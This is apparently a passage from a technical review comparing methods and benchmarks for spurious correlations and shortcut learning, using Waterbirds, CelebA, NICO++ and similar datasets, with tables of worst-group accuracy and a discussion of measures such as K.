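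The pretrained network can matter as much as the method. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on Waterbirds with ERM, starting from different pretrained weights. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on ImageNet, 69.9% with a larger version of ImageNet and 82.7% with 3.6 billion Instagram images. They conclude that larger pretraining datasets give better results, but size alone does not explain the differences, because transformers pretrained with CLIP's method on 400 million or 2.3 billion captioned images reached only about 40%.

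### The value of group labels

SubpopBench tests methods with group labels for both the training and validation sets, for the validation set only, and for neither. Without group labels, methods such as Group DRO treat each class as one group. The table compares worst-group accuracy when both sets have group labels and when neither does.

| Method | Waterbirds, labels | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, labels | CelebA, none | CivilComments, labels | CivilComments, none |
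|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 63.7 | 63.2 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 61.5 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 71.9 | 89.7 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 59.3 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 77.5 | 86.5 | 57.8 | 73.7 | 65.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 72.0 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 48.3 | 64.3 | 51.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 69.6 | 64.4 |

Group DRO lost about 21 points on CelebA without the labels and did worse than ERM on CivilComments. The scores with labels are somewhat too high, because Yang and colleagues used test results to find each method's best performance. But this cannot explain most of the difference, since ERM gained at most 5 points from the same advantage.

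Last-layer retraining lost only 2 points on Waterbirds, probably because each class in the validation set is evenly split between land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. It lost almost 17 points on CelebA, where the validation classes are not evenly split between groups.

### Choosing a model without group labels

A developer without group labels still has to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues tested 14 scores for making these choices. The table shows how many percentage points three of them fell short of choosing by worst-group accuracy on the test data.

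| Score used to choose the model | Average, 12 datasets | CheXpert | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | −2.4 | −0.4 | −5.0 | −0.8 |
| Average accuracy | −10.2 | −30.9 | −18.6 | −7.2 |
| Calibration error | −17.9 | −20.3 | −20.5 | −11.0 |

Accuracy on the worst class requires only class labels and was the best of the 14 scores on ten datasets. It works when the model's weakest group lowers the accuracy of its whole class, as blond men can in CelebA. But it can fail when the exceptions are few and spread evenly across classes. In the example with 1,000 birds, the background rule is 95% accurate on each class and the shape rule 90%, so worst-class accuracy would select the background rule.

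Worst-group accuracy can be a misleading target. On CelebA, last-layer retraining with group labels raised it from 62.6% to 90.4%, but calibration became worse and the lowest precision for any class (the share of predictions of that class that are correct) fell from 76.4% to 63.2%. Yang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off, and it matters in medicine, where low precision can mean many false alarms. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the same method raised the lowest precision on Waterbirds from 60.7% to 77.5%.

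Models could also be chosen by estimating their performance on unlabelled data from the place where they will be used. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten techniques for making such estimates, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

Shortcuts are one possible explanation. Some of the techniques check whether a model's confidence has dropped, but a model that classifies birds by their background is equally confident whether or not the background matches the bird. If half of the new birds have mismatched backgrounds, its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, but its average confidence stays at 95%.

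### Why benchmarks disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports that results often conflict across benchmarks, so a developer who picks the best method on a well-known benchmark may get one that does poorly on other data. In SubpopBench's published scores with known groups, last-layer retraining is the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Across all methods, the scores on these two datasets are negatively correlated.

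Part of the disagreement may be noise. NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, which makes 360 groups with no more than about 50 test images each. If a model is 38% accurate on a group of 50 images, the standard error is about 7 points, which is larger than the 5.8-point standard deviation between methods. The ranking also depends on whether the groups are known. Last-layer retraining had the highest score on NICO++ when they were unknown.

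Bell and colleagues propose three tests that a useful benchmark should pass:

- ERM should fail on some groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, which is 12.7 points for Waterbirds and 0.7 for ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on backgrounds.
- The benchmark should separate good methods from bad ones. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods is 13.9 points for CelebA and 2.2 for ImageNetBG.
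- The benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem, a property called convergent validity. They check whether agreement between benchmarks falls as the problems become less alike.

ImageNetBG fails all three tests. MultiNLI passes the first two but fails the third. Bell and colleagues consider this failure unsurprising because the dataset's creators did not design it to compare debiasing methods.

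### K: how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty

The third test requires a measure of how similar two problems are. The usual one, mutual information, measures how strongly the attribute and the label are correlated, but not whether a model can use the attribute. If someone replaced every Waterbirds background with noise, each image would keep its "land" or "water" background label and the mutual information would stay the same, even though a model could no longer use the background as a shortcut.

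Bell and colleagues therefore train two models, one with ERM and one with group reweighting, and compare how well each predicts the labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}},\, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}},\, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A high $K$ means discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels in that group much more probable. A value near zero means it makes little difference, and a negative value means ERM does better.

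| Dataset | $K$ | Normalised mutual information | Best method in Bell and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 0.11 | Last-layer retraining |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | below 0.001 | Class-balanced loss |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 0.67 | LISA |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 0.13 | Resampling |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 0.04 | Group DRO |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.04 | Focal loss |

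The mutual information figures come from Yang and colleagues. If $K$ is a natural logarithm averaged over test examples, as the size of the values suggests, the reweighted model assigns the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that ERM does on Waterbirds, 11 times on CelebA, and only 0.6 times on NICO++. The difficulty of NICO++ therefore probably doesn't come from the spurious correlation.

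Bell and colleagues found that $K$ rose, as expected, when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. A copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds also had a $K$ of 1.32. Replacing reweighting with Group DRO in the formula gave almost the same values ($r = 0.97$).

However, $K$ seems to measure more than spurious correlation. In CheXpert, patients' race and sex are almost uncorrelated with the label, yet $K$ is slightly higher than for Waterbirds. This may be because group reweighting also corrects class imbalance, which is severe in CheXpert. Debiasing can also help when $K$ is low, as on MultiNLI, where Group DRO considerably raised worst-group accuracy.

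### Choosing the method from the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest calculating $K$ for a new dataset, finding the benchmark with the closest value and using the method that performed best on it. They tested this on eight datasets and compared it with always using Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and always using resampling, which had the best average over the benchmarks they considered valid.

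| New dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Winner on the nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds (the copy of Waterbirds) | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street (household objects by region) | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
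| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

Using the nearest benchmark to choose a method gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. The other four wins were by about one point or less, but on MetaShift the chosen method did 7.7 points worse than resampling, so resampling every time would have given a slightly higher average. The Waterbirds result is also unusually favourable because its nearest benchmark was a copy of Waterbirds.

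Calculating $K$ requires group labels and two training runs. A developer with the labels and enough compute for those runs can often try several methods directly. Bell and colleagues also found that resampling, reweighting, Group DRO and CRT had high and fairly stable scores across benchmarks, so they are reasonable starting points.

### Predicting a method from a dataset's properties

In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) train a model to choose the method for a new dataset, so a developer doesn't have to train anything on that dataset first. The model chooses among ERM, Group DRO, oversampling minority groups, undersampling majority groups, and logit adjustment, which encourages a larger margin on minority groups.

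Its inputs describe the training data. Three of them measure the degree of shift, on a scale where 0.5 means none if the test groups are balanced:

| Input | Meaning | Value for Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| $d_{\text{sc}}$, spurious correlation | Share of images whose background matches the bird | 0.95 |
| $d_{\text{ls}}$, label shift | Share of landbirds | 0.77 |
| $d_{\text{cs}}$, covariate shift | Share of land backgrounds | 0.74 |

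The other inputs are the number of training examples, the number of input dimensions and how readily a model can use the spurious feature. With two classes and two backgrounds, the three shares and the number of examples $n$ determine the size of every group. For instance, the number of landbirds on land is

$$n_{\text{land, land}} = \frac{n\,(d_{\text{sc}} + d_{\text{ls}} + d_{\text{cs}} - 1)}{2}$$

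For Waterbirds this gives 73% of the images, which is the correct share.

To train the selector, Jiang and Teney built many small datasets by sampling from larger ones, such as CelebA and CivilComments, in different proportions. They ran all five methods on each dataset and marked a method as suitable if its worst-group error was within 5 percentage points of the lowest, so several methods could be suitable for the same dataset. The selector then learned to predict these marks from the inputs.

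On new tasks from synthetic, image and text data, the selector's choices gave lower worst-group error than using any one method every time. Its rules were non-linear, so the effect of one dataset property on the choice depended on the others. These results are better evidence that dataset properties can predict which method will work than the nearest-benchmark results are. But the shifts were mostly artificial mixtures of known groups, and Jiang and Teney say the selector is not guaranteed to work on shifts outside the range it was trained on. The main experiments also assume that the developer has labels for the spurious attribute, although Jiang and Teney tested estimated labels too.

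### Very few minority examples

In most comparisons, researchers have enough minority examples to tune their methods. Delzer and Bender removed this advantage by using small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations and keeping the same correlations in the validation data.

They compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods based on explainable AI, which tries to identify what a network relies on:

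- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it, much like the correction that Fein and colleagues applied to reward models.
- RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates minimally changed images that would alter the network's prediction, and adds such images to the training data to break the correlation.

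All of these methods except CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender tested them once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a tool that makes heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. For example, a cluster of horse photographs that the network classified by their copyright tag would reveal a shortcut.

The methods based on explainable AI generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, so methods that work with true labels may be hard to use without them.

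The ranking warrants caution for two reasons. CFKD comes from earlier work led by Bender, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study also applied Group DRO to a model that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers usually apply it from the start of training.

Model selection is unreliable when the validation set contains few minority examples. If it contains two, a model that is right on 60% of such examples has a 36% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 15 models of this quality and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score. The developer then cannot use the validation score to distinguish it from a model that is right on 90% of minority examples.

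Other medical results also vary between tests. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods that try to separate disease features from shortcut features. All of them beat the baseline by 1 to 3 points in one test, and gains reached about 10% in another. Combining feature separation with rebalanced data was among the best approaches in both.

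### Benchmarks and real datasets

Benchmarks may also contain stronger shortcuts than most real data. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, distinguish two properties of a biased dataset. Magnitude is how much a feature changes the probabilities of the labels. For a feature value $a$ of the spurious attribute $s$, they define it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

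$$\rho_a = \text{KL}\big(P(y),\; P(y \mid s=a)\big)$$

Prevalence is the share of examples that contain any feature with a magnitude above a chosen threshold. In the example with 1,000 birds, both backgrounds have a magnitude of 0.83 and every image has one of them, so the prevalence is 1.

Existing benchmarks resemble this example. With a threshold of 0.1, their prevalence is 1. The prevalence is 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web photographs, and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores.

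Low prevalence is common because many shortcuts are rare objects. Suppose that half of 1,000 bird photographs show waterbirds, and that a boat appears in 50 photographs, all of waterbirds. A boat then always indicates a waterbird, but a photograph without a boat still has a 47% chance of showing one, so the absence of a boat barely helps to predict the class.

Kuang and colleagues found that debiasing methods without group labels rely on high prevalence. Many of these methods, such as Just Train Twice, use a first network's mistakes to find the images where a shortcut is misleading. Suppose that only 80 of 1,000 images contain a shortcut and that it is misleading in four of them. If the first network misclassifies those four and 10% of the 920 images without the shortcut, 92 of its 96 errors are unrelated to the shortcut. Giving extra weight to those 96 images would do little to correct the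 network's reliance on the shortcut. Kuang and colleagues propose an addition to these methods and report that it improves results at both high and low prevalence.

Clinical data suggest a similar limit. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods designed to generalize to new domains clearly beat ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM did worse than chance on test data where the correlation was reversed. Even then, the other methods did much worse than a model that ignored the shortcut would.

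*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why success on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Its conditions for removing a shortcut roughly hold when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between environments, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. They may not hold for the subtler, more complex shifts in DomainBed, where no method clearly beat ERM.

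The amount of training data also matters. In the study's Colored MNIST experiment, IRM beat ERM by 3 points with 500 training images (72.0% vs. 69.0%) and by 1 point with 2,000 (91.0% vs. 90.0%). Adding images raised accuracy far more than changing the method did, but this might not hold for ordinary photographs with a stronger shortcut.

### When accuracy rises on both test sets

In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues argued that a benchmark cannot reveal harm from spurious features if models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, is common under natural distribution shifts.

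The bird example shows how the problem can arise. Suppose that a model follows the background rule on a random fraction $w$ of images and the shape rule on the rest. If the background matches the bird in a share $q$ of the test images, the model's accuracy is

$$\text{acc}(w) = 0.9 + (q - 0.9)\,w$$

On the training distribution, $q$ is 0.95, so accuracy rises with $w$. If $q$ falls only to 0.92 at test time, accuracy still rises with $w$, so the models lie on an upward-sloping line and the one that relies most on the background is the best on both test sets. If $q$ falls to 0.5, the line slopes downwards, and models that rely more on the background are less accurate on the shifted test set.

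Some established benchmarks may have this weakness. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the satellite dataset in WILDS tests models on images from later years but does not reverse the correlations in the training data. Waterbirds and CelebA test spurious correlations, but not in new domains. Colored MNIST tests both, though its digits are much simpler than real photographs.

The other benchmarks are still useful despite this objection. A developer can use Camelyon17 to test how well a tumour classifier works at a new hospital, whether or not the classifier uses shortcuts. The result is misleading only if the developer takes a high score as proof that the classifier has stopped using shortcuts.

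Reporting each kind of test example separately makes reliance on shortcuts easier to see. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) did this for ActorCorr, a text dataset in which a cue involving actors is correlated with the label:

| Test examples | ERM accuracy (%) | IRM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading or helpful cue | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |
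| Simple average | 73.4 | 70.4 |

ERM has the higher average accuracy, but IRM is almost 10 points more accurate when the cue is misleading. A benchmark that reported only the average would rank ERM higher, even though it depends more on the shortcut.
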